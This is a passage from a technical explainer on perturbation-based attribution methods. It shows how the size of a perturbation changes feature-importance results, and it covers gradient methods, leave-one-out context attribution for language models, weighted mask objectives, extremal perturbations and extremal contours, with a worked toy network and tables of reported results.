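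Neither practice can reveal a backup if it changes one input at a time. Lowering a and b together can, but only if the reduction is large enough. If the analyst reduces features by a fraction t of their value, lowering c causes 0.2t of damage. Lowering a and b together causes no damage up to t = 0.5, because their sum is still at least 1. Above t = 0.5, it causes 1.4t − 0.7 of damage.

| Reduction t | Damage from a and b | Damage from c | Damage from c and d |
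|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| 0.6 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| 0.7 | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.21 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.30 |

The pair a and b overtakes c at a reduction of t ≈ 0.58, and overtakes the pair c and d at t ≈ 0.64. An analyst who tried reductions of 10%, 20% and 50% would see no sign that a and b matter, and might wrongly take the agreement between the three settings as confirmation that they don't.

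### The gradient as the limit of vanishing size

As a change shrinks to nothing, so does its damage. However, the damage divided by the size of the change usually approaches a definite value, which is the gradient:

gradient for c = limit, as h approaches 0, of (damage from lowering c by h) / h

Covert and colleagues therefore describe gradient methods as using infinitesimal perturbations. For the four-feature network, the gradients are 0 for a, 0 for b, 0.2 for c and 0.1 for d, which gives the same ranking as the one-feature window. One backward pass computes the gradients for all the features, so an infinitesimal perturbation takes the least compute of any size.

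The gradient measures damage per unit of change, so using it to predict the effect of fully removing a feature assumes that this rate stays constant. For two features changed together, this prediction also adds up the damage from changing each one alone, so it misses any effect that appears only when both change, such as when a feature and its backup are both lost.

SmoothGrad, which Sarpong and Commey include in their survey, adds random noise to the input many times and averages the size of the gradients. The noise level determines how far the samples spread around the input, so the user must again choose a perturbation size. Sarpong and Commey describe this choice as a compromise between locality and stability. In the four-feature network, the gradient for a is zero unless the noise pushes a + b below 1. If the noise on each feature has a standard deviation of 0.1, the sum would have to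 fall by seven of its standard deviations. For a to score higher than c, the noise would need a standard deviation of about 1.25, which is more than the features' range.

### Removing text from a language model's context

Applications often give a language model documents, called the context, to consult along with the user's question. To find out which parts of the context an answer depended on, researchers remove some of the text and measure how much less probable the original answer becomes. They may remove one piece, about half of the context or all of it.

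Leave-one-out means removing one piece at a time. The share removed depends on how the analyst divides the text: 20% for one of five equally long passages, but only about 1% for one of 98 sentences. The method is appealing because it directly shows what would happen without that piece. *Does the Selected Object Reach the Reader?* (2026) reports that deleting the one relevant passage lowered the share of exactly correct answers by 77.6 percentage points. The share was 81.4 points higher after a sham deletion that kept this passage than after the real deletion. The effect is unusually large because the study used 64 questions for which the passage had already made the difference between a right and a wrong answer.

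*PICASO* (2025) compares leave-one-out with the opposite extreme, which gives the model only one passage at a time. Leave-one-out was better at picking the passage relevant to a question. However, it can take a lot of computation, because a prompt of n tokens (words or parts of words) needs n runs. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) shows how to estimate all n effects with a number of runs that depends on the desired accuracy but not on n, provided the model's response meets a mathematical stability condition.

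Neither result helps when two passages state the same fact, because removing one leaves the fact available in the other. The analyst can then also draw the wrong conclusion about what the model knew from memory. One procedure in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) divides each positive leave-one-out effect by the sum of the positive effects. If a passage's share is less than an equal share, the procedure attributes its content to the model's own knowledge. If a, b, c and d were passages with the same effects as the features in the four-feature network, this rule would attribute c and d to the context and a and b to memory.

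*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) instead removes about half of the context. It removes random subsets of sentences, measures the log-odds of the original answer without them, and fits a linear formula that gives most sentences a score of zero. Every subset is equally likely to be chosen, and most subsets of a long list contain about half of it. With 98 sentences, about 95% of the random versions lack between 39 and 59. In one example of that length, 32 runs were enough because only two sentences mattered much. LIME's original sampling draws the number of pieces first, so it tries small and large removals equally often.

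Repeating the runs for every new answer still takes a lot of compute. To avoid this, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, use random removals to train a formula that predicts a removal's effect from the model's attention weights, which are numbers the model already computes when it draws on earlier text. The formula needs no further removals for a new answer.

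Removing the whole context shows whether the answer needed any of it. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) tested how well different removals distinguish answers taken from the documents from answers given from memory. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, removing single passages scored between 0.54 and 0.67 across six models. Removing the entire context scored 0.79 on average when they measured the change in output only at the disputed word, but 0.67 to 0.70 when they measured it over the whole sentence. So much of the advantage came from measuring the effect at the disputed word rather than from removing more text.

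To establish which answers came from memory, Abbas and colleagues changed a fact, usually a date, throughout the documents and asked the question again. If the model repeated the original date, they counted the answer as coming from memory. The strength of this perturbation is the number of years by which the date moves, and it changed the result considerably:

| Change to the date | Answers from memory, 7-billion-parameter model | Answers from memory, 14-billion-parameter model |
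|---|---|---|
| 2 to 5 years | 4.6% | 8.5% |
| 18 to 40 years | 8.2% | 13.3% |
| 120 to 200 years | 16.3% | 17.6% |

At first, they changed the dates in the text of the passages but not in the titles, so an answer that seemed to come from memory could have come from a title. Correcting this roughly halved the measured rates of answering from memory.

### Small sizes, large sizes and averages

Small changes are better when the question is about small changes. If a sensor is accurate to within 2%, moving its reading by 2% shows whether its errors could matter, and a score of zero for a is the correct answer. Small changes also help to locate an effect. For example, a patch over only a dog's eye can separate the eye's effect from the ear's, unlike a patch over the whole head. Small changes also stay closer to the original input, where a linear formula is more likely to fit.

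Larger changes are needed to find out what a network depends on when several features carry the same information. They also leave the network less context for inferring what was removed. Petsiuk and colleagues observe that a good classifier can usually fill in a small blurred region from its surroundings. However, a large removal mixes the effects of many features and may produce an input unlike anything the network was trained on.

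Combining several sizes can give some of both advantages. Mazini Rodrigues, Boutry and Najman (2024), in *Reasoning with trees*, divide an image into large regions, then into smaller regions within them, and measure how much hiding each one damages the prediction. A small region also inherits importance from the larger regions that contain it. In their example, a dog's eyes rank higher than its owner's because the dog's face as a whole matters to the prediction. In tests of one network on photographs of cats and dogs, hiding the regions that their best version selected changed the predicted class in 63% of the images, compared with 5% for a sliding window. That version also fitted its regions to the pixels that influenced the network most, so combining sizes may account for only part of the gain.

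The Shapley value, a method from game theory, averages over sizes more systematically. It measures what a feature adds to the output when different numbers of the other features are missing, and gives each number equal weight. For the four-feature network, the contributions are:

| Other features missing | Average contribution of a | Contribution of c | Contribution of d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
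| 1 | 0.23 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.47 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Shapley value | 0.35 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The average ranks a above c, and b has the same score as a by symmetry. But a feature that always added 0.35 would get the same Shapley value as a, which adds nothing when b is present and 0.7 when b is missing. The separate rows show this difference, so they are worth reporting alongside the average.

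## Adding size and damage into one weighted objective

Instead of fixing a size in advance, an analyst can put a price on size and let a search decide how much to remove. The price is a weight in a formula that gives each candidate perturbation a single value:

value = damage − weight × size

The search looks for the perturbation with the highest objective value. Raising the weight penalises size more, which favours smaller perturbations. Covert and colleagues describe Fong and Vedaldi's deletion search as minimising the remaining output plus a weight times the number of features removed. This has the same solution as maximising the objective here, because damage is the original output minus the remaining output.

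Three papers from 2017 to 2020 shaped this approach for photographs. Later methods have changed or dropped the size term, though some still use a weighted sum.

### Fong and Vedaldi's deletion objective

Fong and Vedaldi gave each photograph a mask of 28 by 28 cells and searched for the mask that minimises this sum:

0.0001 × removed area + 0.01 × roughness + probability of the class

The removed area is at most 784, the number of cells in the mask. Roughness is the sum of the cubed differences between neighbouring cells, and penalising it guards against artefacts. The probability is the softmax output for the chosen class on the photograph blurred by the mask, averaged over small random shifts.

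At each step, the algorithm enlarges the mask to the size of the photograph, applies the blur and runs the network. It then uses the gradient to adjust all the cells at once. Fong and Vedaldi ran 300 steps per photograph on GoogLeNet, an image classifier.

To test whether the masks were small, Fong and Vedaldi drew the tightest box around the part of each map above a threshold, blurred everything inside the box and measured the probability again. They tried thresholds from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 and kept the smallest box that produced 80%, 90%, 95% or 99% of the drop in probability caused by blurring the whole image. At all four levels, their boxes were on average smaller than those from the other methods tested. The test favours their method somewhat, because the masks were optimised using the same blur. However, in a separate test on 5,000 images, simplified versions of the masks also lowered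 the score quickly when the removed region was filled with a constant colour or noise.

### What the size weight buys

With a weight of 0.0001 per cell, deleting all 784 cells adds 784 × 0.0001 = 0.078 to the objective, in units of softmax probability. Lowering the probability by 0.01 therefore offsets the deletion of 100 cells, or 13% of the image. Suppose one mask removes 10% of the image and leaves a probability of 0.05, while another removes 40% and leaves 0.01. Ignoring roughness, their totals are 0.058 and 0.041, so the second mask scores better even though it removes four times as much of the image. For a confidently classified photograph, these settings give damage much more influence than size.

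The same weight restricts deletion much more when the classifier's original probability is low. Fong and Vedaldi's *Supplementary Materials for “Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation”* shows masks for 50 photographs of sunglasses, with GoogLeNet's original probability for each. In 31 of them the probability is below 0.078, so the size penalty for deleting the whole image would exceed any possible drop in probability. In four it rounds to 0.000, so the penalty for removing more than five cells would already exceed any possible drop.

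The objective also penalizes roughness, and this penalty affects the size of the removed region. A full jump from 0 to 1 between two neighbouring cells adds 0.01, as much as removing 100 cells. Cutting out a sharp-edged square of 5 by 5 cells would add 0.0025 for its area and 0.2 for its 20 jumps. A soft edge adds far less but has to spread over more cells. Fong and Vedaldi noticed that their method failed to highlight very small objects, and they attributed this to the size and smoothness terms.

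They also used masks to remove features inside a network instead of pixels. The grids there have different sizes, and they found that smaller grids needed a larger size weight. Multiplying each weight by the number of cells gives the price of deleting everything:

| Network and grid | Size weight | Price of deleting everything |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, 27 by 27 | 0.0001 | 0.07 |
| AlexNet, 13 by 13 | 0.005 | 0.85 |
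| AlexNet, 6 by 6 | 0.01 | 0.36 |
| VGG-16, 112 by 112 | 0.00005 | 0.63 |
| VGG-16, 28 by 28 | 0.0001 | 0.08 |
| VGG-16, 7 by 7 | 0.01 | 0.49 |

The penalty for removal varies more than tenfold, even within one network. A mask from one layer may therefore be larger than a mask from another simply because removal was penalized less there.

### Dabkowski and Gal's four terms

With a mask that is 1 in the chosen region and 0 elsewhere, Dabkowski and Gal's hybrid of preservation and deletion minimises a sum of four terms:

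10 × roughness + 0.001 × average mask value − log(probability with only the region kept) + 5 × (probability with the region removed)^0.3

With the exponent of 0.3, lowering the last probability still reduces the last term noticeably when that probability is already small. Lowering it from 0.01 to 0.001 reduces the term by 0.63, compared with 0.045 without the exponent.

The printed size weight is extremely low. Expanding the region to cover the whole image adds only 0.001 to the objective, about as much as letting the kept region's probability fall from 1 to 0.999. A term this small can hardly explain the tight masks in the paper, so either the experiments used a different value or something else kept the masks small. One candidate is that Dabkowski and Gal gave their system a false label in 30% of training cases and applied only the size term, so it could do well in those cases only by returning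 an empty mask.

Optimising each mask separately took more than 100 steps per image and produced masks that overfitted the image. Preventing artefacts then required a heavy smoothness penalty, which blurred the masks. A second network, trained on 250,000 images to predict a mask for any image, could process more than 100 images per second.

They compared the methods by localisation error, the share of images in which a box around the mask fails to match the box people drew around the object. The error was 36.9% for their network, 43.1% for Fong and Vedaldi's masks and 46.3% for a fixed box in the middle of the image. This measures how well a mask outlines the object, not what the classifier relied on. Fong and Vedaldi had not expected to do especially well on it, because a deletion search looks for the smallest part that matters, such as a dog's face.

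### Removing the components one by one

Many variants of these objectives existed by 2020. In *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Map Methods for Model Interpretability*, Phang, Park and Geras (2020) rebuilt the approach piece by piece to see which parts helped. They trained a masking network first with one fixed classifier, then with a pool of classifiers that kept learning from masked images. The table gives the localisation error on images held out from training.

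| Version | Fixed classifier | Classifiers that keep learning |
|---|---|---|
| deletion or preservation alone | 39.7% to 41.2% | 34.0% to 40.3% |
| both goals | 35.7% | 33.4% |
| both goals, masking network sees only the last two blocks of layers | 36.1% | 33.2% |
| the same, with a blurred fill | 36.2% | 34.2% |
| the same, with a generated fill | 39.4% to 39.6% | 33.6% to 38.7% |
| the same, with a generated fill and masks of only 0 and 1 | 42.9% | 38.1% |

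Using both goals helped, and so did letting the classifiers keep learning. Elaborate fills and strictly binary masks did not improve localisation. The masking network also needed little data. With 10 training images per class, its error on the official test images was 38.5%, compared with 35.8% after full training.

The right-hand column is less useful for measuring feature importance. Phang and colleagues point out that a mask trained against a changing pool of classifiers shows what some classifier might use, and may not explain any particular one. The left-hand column is more relevant to an analyst explaining a single network.

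Their treatment of size differs from the 2017 papers in two ways. They gave preservation and deletion separate size weights, which they found highly beneficial. With the fixed classifier, the best weights were 1 for preservation and 10 for deletion. They also penalised size only when the classifier recognised the kept part or failed to recognise the image without it.

### What came after

In 2019, Fong and colleagues replaced the penalty on area with a fixed area. In 2024, Singh and Namboodiri removed the size term in *Saliency as a Schedule*. Their method ranks all the pixels, turns the ranking into 20 nested masks with evenly spaced areas, and optimises the total score over the masks.

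That nesting means a ranking can't always give the best set at every size. In the four-feature network, the best single deletion is c, but the best pair is a and b. The ranking with the highest total damage across all four sizes removes a, b, c and d in that order. Its total is 2.6, but it does no damage at size one.

*Start Smart* (Uendes, Yu and Hoogendoorn, 2025) tested recent methods that apply the mask to wave-like components of an image instead of its pixels. These methods still add a weighted size term to the change in the prediction.

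### From a weight to a size

For the four-feature network, the table gives the value of the most damaging deletion at each size, from no features to all four.

| Weight | Nothing | c | a and b | a, b and c | All four | Highest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0 | −0.2 | −0.1 | −0.3 | −0.6 | nothing |
| 0.25 | 0 | −0.05 | 0.2 | 0.15 | 0 | a and b |
| 0.15 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.4 | 0.45 | 0.4 | a, b and c |
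| 0.05 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.8 | all four |

At weights above 0.35, the search removes nothing, because the size penalty for any removal exceeds the damage it causes. Between 0.2 and 0.35, it removes a and b. Between 0.1 and 0.2, it also removes c, because the extra 0.2 of damage exceeds the added size penalty. Below 0.1, it removes everything.

A small change in the weight can therefore have no effect or a large one. Raising the weight from 0.21 to 0.34 changes nothing, but raising it further to 0.36 reduces the number of removed features from two to zero. The analyst cannot know where these jumps are without running the search at several weights.

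### Sets that no weight can reach

No weight makes c alone the best choice, even though c is the most damaging single feature. On the trade-off curve, a straight line from removing nothing (damage 0) to removing a and b (damage 0.7) passes through 0.35 at size one. Removing c gives a damage of 0.2, which is below that line.

Any point below such a line has a lower value than some other option at every weight. The average value of "nothing" and "a and b" is (0 + 0.7 − 2 × weight) / 2, or 0.35 − weight. The value of c is 0.2 − weight, which is always 0.15 below that average, so at least one of the other two must have a higher value than c. Partly removing features never gives a higher value than the best full removal.

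*Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) describes the same problem in neural network training and gives an extreme case. The task is to minimize cos(x) for x between 0 and π/2 while keeping sin(x) at or below 0.5, and the answer is x = π/6. If the limit is replaced with a weighted sin(x) term in the objective, no weight gives a value of x between 0 and π/2. Any weight below 1 gives x = π/2, which breaks the limit, and any weight above 1 gives x = 0, where cos(x) is largest.

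A weighted objective can reach every point on the trade-off curve when each additional feature adds less damage than the one before. In the four-feature network, the successive increases in damage are 0.2, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. The second increase is larger than the first because a and b are backups for each other, and backups tend to create points on the curve that no weight can reach.

Getting a and b instead of c matters little if the goal is to learn what the positive decision depends on. But someone who can examine or change only one feature needs to know about c, which a weighted objective will never return if the search works properly.

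### Where the search starts

A computer cannot compare every combination of 784 cells, so it follows the gradient from a starting mask, and the result can depend on that mask.

With a weight of 0.25, the best set is a and b, with a value of 0.2. Starting from the intact input, a small reduction in either a or b alone does no damage but still incurs the size penalty, so the value falls by 0.25 per unit removed. Removing c adds 0.2 per unit but incurs a penalty of 0.25, and removing d is worse. Every first step lowers the value, so the search stops at the intact input.

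Reducing a and b together does not help at first:

| Share of a and b removed | Damage | Price | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.125 | −0.125 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| 0.75 | 0.35 | 0.375 | −0.025 |
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

The value falls until half of each feature is removed, and becomes positive only when about 78% of each is removed. A search that takes only uphill steps cannot cross this dip. Starting with all four features removed works better. Restoring c or d then lowers the size penalty by more than it lowers the damage, while restoring a or b lowers the damage by 0.7 per unit and the penalty by only 0.25. The search therefore ends with only a and b removed.

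| Weight | Best set | Search from the intact input | Search from everything removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | nothing | nothing | a and b |
| 0.25 | a and b | nothing | a and b |
| 0.15 | a, b and c | c | a, b and c |
| 0.05 | all four | c and d | all four |

A search that starts from the intact input does not remove a or b at any weight. At a weight of 0.15 it returns c, which is not the best set at any weight. Such a result suggests that the search got stuck. A search that starts with everything removed can instead remove too much. At a weight of 0.4 it keeps a and b removed, although removing nothing would be better.

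Fong and Vedaldi's experience with photographs fits this pattern. They tried starting masks with every cell at 0, 0.5, 1 or a random value, but a mask that already suppressed the score worked best. To make one, they placed a blurred disc in the centre of the image and increased its radius in steps of 5 pixels until it lowered the score by at least 99% as much as blurring the whole image would. If no disc was enough, they started with the whole image blurred. They do not say why this start worked best, but saturation is a plausible reason, since the first slight blur may barely change a confident prediction.

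Uendes and colleagues measured the effect of the starting mask in preservation searches on 500 photographs. They compared a mask that keeps everything, a uniform random mask and a gradient-based mask, which keeps more of the pixels to which the output is most sensitive. They scored each mask by how much of the prediction it preserved relative to the information it kept. For the 2017 pixel mask, the gradient start scored 2.09 points higher than the keep-everything start after 50 steps but only 0.33 higher after 300, which was not statistically significant. It still scored 1.12 points higher than the random start. For ShearletX, one of the newer methods, the gradient start's advantage over the keep-everything start grew from 53 points to 236. When they reversed the gradient start, so that it removed the most sensitive pixels, the search did not recover.

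Starting from the gradient would not help a deletion search on the four-feature network, because the gradients for a and b are both zero. Qi, Khorram and Li (2019) instead changed the direction of the steps. Their method, I-GOS, averages gradients over a series of images between the current one and one with everything removed, to keep the search from getting stuck. In the four-feature network, the gradient for a is 0 over the first half of that path and 0.7 over the second half, which averages 0.35. This exceeds the 0.25 penalty for removing a feature, so the search starts removing a and b even from the intact input. It finds the best set at all four weights in the table.

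### A price without a unit

Adding area and probability into one objective requires a weight that converts one into the other, and there is no natural conversion. Fong and colleagues object that the network's response, the mask's area and its smoothness have no common unit, so different weights give different masks and there is no clear way to compare them. Singh and Namboodiri add that the weights need tuning for each dataset.

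Ramirez and colleagues report similar trouble when training networks. In one example, they wanted a network to use half of its parameters and had to train it seven times to find a suitable weight. Two runs bracketed the target and five narrowed it down. A mask search takes far less computation than training a network, but the right weight can differ from image to image. Seven searches of 300 steps would take 2,100 steps per image.

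One option is to tune the weight on held-out inputs. Phang and colleagues did this with 50,000 images, choosing from 96 combinations of two size weights and a smoothness weight. They judged each combination by how well its masks agreed with boxes that people had drawn around objects. If a classifier recognises boats by the water around them, this target favours weights that produce masks without the water, which hides the classifier's reliance on it. Tuning for a chosen average mask size avoids that bias, but individual masks can still be much larger or smaller than the average.

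Another reply is to normalise both terms, expressing size as a share of the input and damage as a share of the damage from removing everything. A weight of 1 then means that removing another 1% of the input must add at least 1% of the possible damage to improve the objective. If a full blur brings the probability to zero, Fong and Vedaldi's setting amounts to a normalised weight of about 0.09 for a photograph that starts at a probability of 0.9, and 1.6 for one that starts at 0.05. Fixing the normalised weight instead would give both photographs the same trade-off between size and damage.

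Dabkowski and Gal normalise in a different way in a score they use to evaluate finished masks:

score = log(area of the crop as a share of the image) − log(probability for the crop)

Lower scores are better. The crop is the smallest rectangle containing the whole region, and areas below 5% count as 5%. Halving the area improves the score exactly as much as doubling the probability, whatever the image size. How to trade area against probability is still a choice, but the reader can see what it is.

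Normalising makes weights easier to interpret and to reuse across inputs, but it does not fill the gaps in the trade-off curve. In the four-feature network, dividing size by four multiplies the three switching weights by four, to 1.4, 0.8 and 0.4, and still no weight selects c. A weighted objective is reasonable when the analyst has no particular size in mind and can say how much damage an extra feature must do to be worth removing. Ramirez and colleagues also accept weights for soft preferences, and criticise them only when there is a definite limit to meet.

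## Fixing one goal and optimising the other

An analyst who has a definite limit in mind can do without a weight. The limit can apply to either goal:

- Fix the size, and among all perturbations of that size find the one that does the most damage.
- Fix the required damage, and among all perturbations that do at least that much find the smallest.

Solving the first problem at every size gives the whole trade-off curve, and the answer to the second can be read from it. For the four-feature network, with size as the number of features removed, the answers are:

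| Requirement | Best deletion | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| remove one feature | c | 0.2 |
| remove two features | a and b | 0.7 |
| remove three features | a, b and c | 0.9 |
| do at least 0.2 damage | c | 0.2 |
| do at least 0.5 damage | a and b | 0.7 |
| do at least 0.8 damage | a, b and c | 0.9 |

No weight could select c alone. A fixed size of one can, because c then competes only with a, b and d.

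Fixing the size suits comparisons between inputs or between networks, since every result covers the same amount of input. Fixing the damage makes more sense when a particular output level is meaningful, such as the threshold for granting a loan, but it can leave ties. If the required damage is 0.1, for example, removing c and removing d both qualify at size one, and the rule ranks them equally even though removing c does twice the damage. Breaking such ties requires putting the goals in order of priority.

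### Extremal perturbations

Fong and colleagues call a perturbation extremal if no other perturbation of the same area has a greater effect on the output. They mostly searched for regions to keep, so the effect they maximised was the raw score of the correct class with everything outside the region blurred. For each photograph, the procedure is:

1. Choose a target area, such as 10% of the image.
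2. Start from a mask that keeps everything. Follow the gradient for 1,600 steps to raise the score, while a penalty pulls the mask towards the target area.
3. Repeat for areas of 5%, 10%, 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%.
4. Return the mask with the smallest area whose score reaches a threshold. In their experiments, the threshold was the score of the intact photograph.

The penalty in step 2 has to do more than fix the total of the mask values. A mask with a value of 0.1 everywhere has the right total for a 10% target but has not selected anything. Fong and colleagues therefore sort the mask values from lowest to highest and compare them with an ideal list, which is all zeros followed by all ones:

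penalty = sum of (sorted mask value − ideal value)²

Suppose the target is to keep two features out of four. The mask values 0.9, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.1 are sorted into 0.1, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9, then compared with the ideal list 0, 0, 1, 1. The penalty is the sum of the squared differences, 0.01 + 0.04 + 0.16 + 0.01 = 0.22. Four values of 0.5 add up to the target of 2, but their penalty is 1. The penalty pushes the two highest values towards 1 and the others towards 0, wherever they are in the image.

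This penalty also has a weight, but the weight does not set a trade-off between mask size and the other goal. It starts at 300 and doubles twice during the search. This is large enough to force the mask close to the target area, and above that level the exact value makes little difference. Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi explain in *Supplementary Materials for “Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks”* that the match is never perfect because the mask has soft edges, so some values always lie between 0 and 1. The edges are soft because the method builds the mask by spreading each value of a coarse grid into a smooth blob, so the objective needs no roughness term.

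The supplement also compares the new masks with those from Fong and Vedaldi's 2017 method. The older masks consistently form one connected patch, while the new ones can pick out several separate objects. Fong and colleagues find some of the older masks unstable, which they think is probably due in part to competition between the size and smoothness terms. Some of the contrast may arise because the older masks explain a different network.

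### Whether a smaller mask would do

Fong and colleagues argue that a single extremal mask is informative about a whole family of perturbations, because any smaller mask must score below the threshold. This follows from the definition of an extremal mask, but a real search may miss a smaller mask that reaches the threshold, either because it didn't try that area or because the optimiser didn't find the mask.

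The first limit is the spacing of the areas. The supplement prints the chosen area for 58 photographs:

| Chosen area | Photographs |
|---|---|
| 5% | 3 |
| 10% | 17 |
| 20% | 27 |
| 40% | 9 |
| 60% | 1 |
| 80% | 1 |

For the 27 photographs at 20%, the search at 10% failed and the search at 20% succeeded. No area in between was tried, so the chosen area could be nearly twice the smallest one that works. If the score always rises with area, the analyst can start in the middle of the range and halve the range after each search. This finds the smallest area that works to within 1% of the image in seven searches, compared with six for the original sweep.

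Fong and colleagues tested whether the score rises with area, and 98.45% of ImageNet photographs passed. But the test covers only areas below the chosen one. With the six areas given earlier, a photograph whose chosen area is 5% or 10% has no pair of areas to compare, so it passes automatically. This applies to 20 of the 58 photographs, and another 27, whose chosen area is 20%, have only one pair. The score can fall above the chosen area. The porcupine scored higher with about 15% of the photograph visible than with all of it, so the score must fall somewhere between those two areas.

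The other limit is that the optimiser may miss the best mask. In the four-feature network, a deletion search of size two that follows the gradient from the intact input removes c and d, for a damage of 0.3. This wrongly suggests that no pair does more damage and that reaching 0.5 takes all four features, when removing a and b is enough. If a mask reaches the threshold, its area is sufficient, but failing to find one does not show that the area is too small. Running the search from several starting masks and keeping the best result makes it less likely to miss such a mask.

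The threshold also affects which features must be kept. Keeping a alone gives an output of 0.7, which is enough for a positive decision. Matching the intact output of 1.0 requires keeping c, d and either a or b. Fong and colleagues note that the threshold could instead be a fraction of the original score.

Their choice of the raw score also matters for the tests inside a network, where they kept or removed whole channels, each of which is the response of one learned detector across the image. The layer had 528 channels, and they tried 21 different values for the number to keep. In 17 of the 40 examples in the supplement, a single channel was enough to match the original raw score. Because the raw score ignores the competing classes, this does not establish that the network would still have chosen the same class.

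### Adding up masks of different sizes

Fong and colleagues also tested their method on the pointing game, which checks whether the highest point of an importance map falls on the object that people labelled. A mask of zeros and ones has no single highest point, so they ran the search at four areas, added the four masks together and smoothed the sum. They used areas from 2.5% to 20% for the PASCAL VOC photographs and from 1.8% to 10% for COCO, whose objects are smaller. The table gives the percentage of hits for two networks and includes other methods for comparison, among them Grad-CAM, which is based on gradients inside the network.

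| Method | PASCAL, VGG16 | PASCAL, ResNet50 | COCO, VGG16 | COCO, ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| always the centre of the image | 69.6 | 69.6 | 27.8 | 27.8 |
| RISE | 86.9 | 86.4 | 50.8 | 54.7 |
| Grad-CAM | 86.6 | 90.4 | 54.2 | 57.3 |
| extremal masks, added up | 88.0 | 88.9 | 51.5 | 56.5 |

The extremal masks ranked first among the tested methods only in the first column. Like localisation error, the pointing game measures agreement with human labels, not what the classifier relied on.

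Adding the masks is harmless when they are nested, meaning that each larger mask contains the smaller ones, because the sum is then highest inside the smallest mask. The best deletions in the four-feature network are not nested, since the best single deletion is c and the best pair is a and b. Adding those two masks gives a, b and c one point each and d none, so a reader cannot tell that c is the best single deletion or that a and b matter only as a pair. Adding the masks for all four sizes gives 3, 3, 3 and 1, which still leaves a, b and c tied. In a photograph, a spot that lies in the three larger masks would score higher than the smallest mask if the smallest mask lay outside them. Showing the masks side by side, each with its area, avoids the problem.

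### Bisection on a weight

If software only handles a weighted objective, its user can still aim for a required effect by adjusting the weight and searching again. In *Generative Counterfactual Introspection for Explainable Deep Learning*, Liu, Kailkhura and colleagues (2019) looked for the smallest edit to an image that makes a classifier choose a different class. They turned this requirement into a weighted sum of the classifier's error on the new class and the amount of change. To reach the minimum change, they suggested updating the weight by bisection (repeatedly halving the range that contains it), but they did not report how well this works.

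Their weight multiplies the effect, but the reasoning is the same for a weight on size. Bisection needs the damage to move in one direction as the weight changes, and with an exact search it does. Take a lower weight w₁ and a higher weight w₂, with best candidates of damage D₁ and D₂ and size S₁ and S₂. Each candidate is at least as good as the other at its own weight:

D₁ − w₁S₁ ≥ D₂ − w₁S₂

D₂ − w₂S₂ ≥ D₁ − w₂S₁

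Adding the two lines gives (w₂ − w₁)(S₁ − S₂) ≥ 0, so S₁ is at least S₂. The first line then implies that D₁ is at least D₂. Lowering the weight therefore never reduces the damage. The analyst lowers the weight if the damage is too small and raises it otherwise.

For the four-feature network with a required damage of 0.5, starting from a range of 0 to 1, the steps are:

| Weight | Best set | Damage | Next step |
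|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | nothing | 0 | lower the weight |
| 0.25 | a and b | 0.7 | raise it |
| 0.375 | nothing | 0 | lower it |
| 0.3125 | a and b | 0.7 | raise it |

The weight converges to 0.35 and the search returns a and b, which is correct. If the required damage is only 0.2, the search takes the same steps and again returns a and b, but this is wrong because removing c alone would have been enough. Further halving cannot help, because no weight selects c.

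Bisection also has the faults of the search it repeats. At any weight above zero, a gradient search from the intact input never removes more than c and d, so it cannot reach a damage of 0.5. Bisection would keep lowering the weight towards zero without ever reaching that target.

If two nearly equal weights give very different sizes, the answer may lie in the gap between those sizes. The analyst can then fix the size at each value inside the gap and search there.

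### Contours with a target area

Even with a fixed area, a dense mask can still scatter its pixels. *Extremal Contours* (Karimzadeh, Alonso and colleagues, 2025) allows only regions inside a smooth closed curve, every point of which is visible from a central point. With the paper's usual settings, 13 numbers describe the curve. The method measures the effect on the network's embedding, its internal summary of the image. The embedding of the kept region should resemble that of the whole image, and the embedding of the image without the region should not.

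They control the area in two ways. Their standard method is a weighted objective whose size weight changes during the search:

size weight = min(5, 1 / (1 − similarity))

Similarity is measured between the embedding of the kept region and that of the original image. The weight on the size penalty is 1 at a similarity of 0, 2 at 0.5, and 5 from 0.8 upwards. The region can therefore grow while it preserves the embedding poorly, and is penalised more heavily for its size once it preserves the embedding well. This avoids tuning a weight for each image, but the formula and the cap of 5 still determine how size is traded off against similarity.

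Karimzadeh and colleagues instead set a target area. They replace the size term with a penalty on the difference between the actual and target areas, then vary the target from 10% to 70% of the image. Drawn together, the curves look like contour lines on a map. As expected, larger regions preserved the embedding better.

They tested the contours on 100 photographs from ImageNet and 100 from COCO, using a standard ResNet-50 and DINO, a network trained without labels. The table shows the share of each map's total importance that fell within the area people marked as the object.

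| Method | COCO, ResNet-50 | COCO, DINO | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | ImageNet, DINO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| extremal masks | 0.514 | 0.538 | 0.806 | 0.758 |
| extremal contours | 0.602 | 0.652 | 0.779 | 0.814 |

The contours did better in three of the four columns, but the 95% confidence intervals overlap in all four. A compact, rounded region also has an advantage on a test that rewards covering one object.

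There is less evidence that the contours reflect what the network relies on. The contours scored 0.050 for ResNet-50 on a separate measure of whether removing highly scored regions lowers the prediction, compared with 0.091 for the extremal masks. For DINO, the paper gives 0.045 in one table and −0.033 in another. The contours also took longer to compute, at 8.6 seconds per image compared with 6.1 for the extremal masks. Karimzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that the curve cannot follow holes or deep indentations and captures elongated objects poorly.

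### Choosing at most k regions

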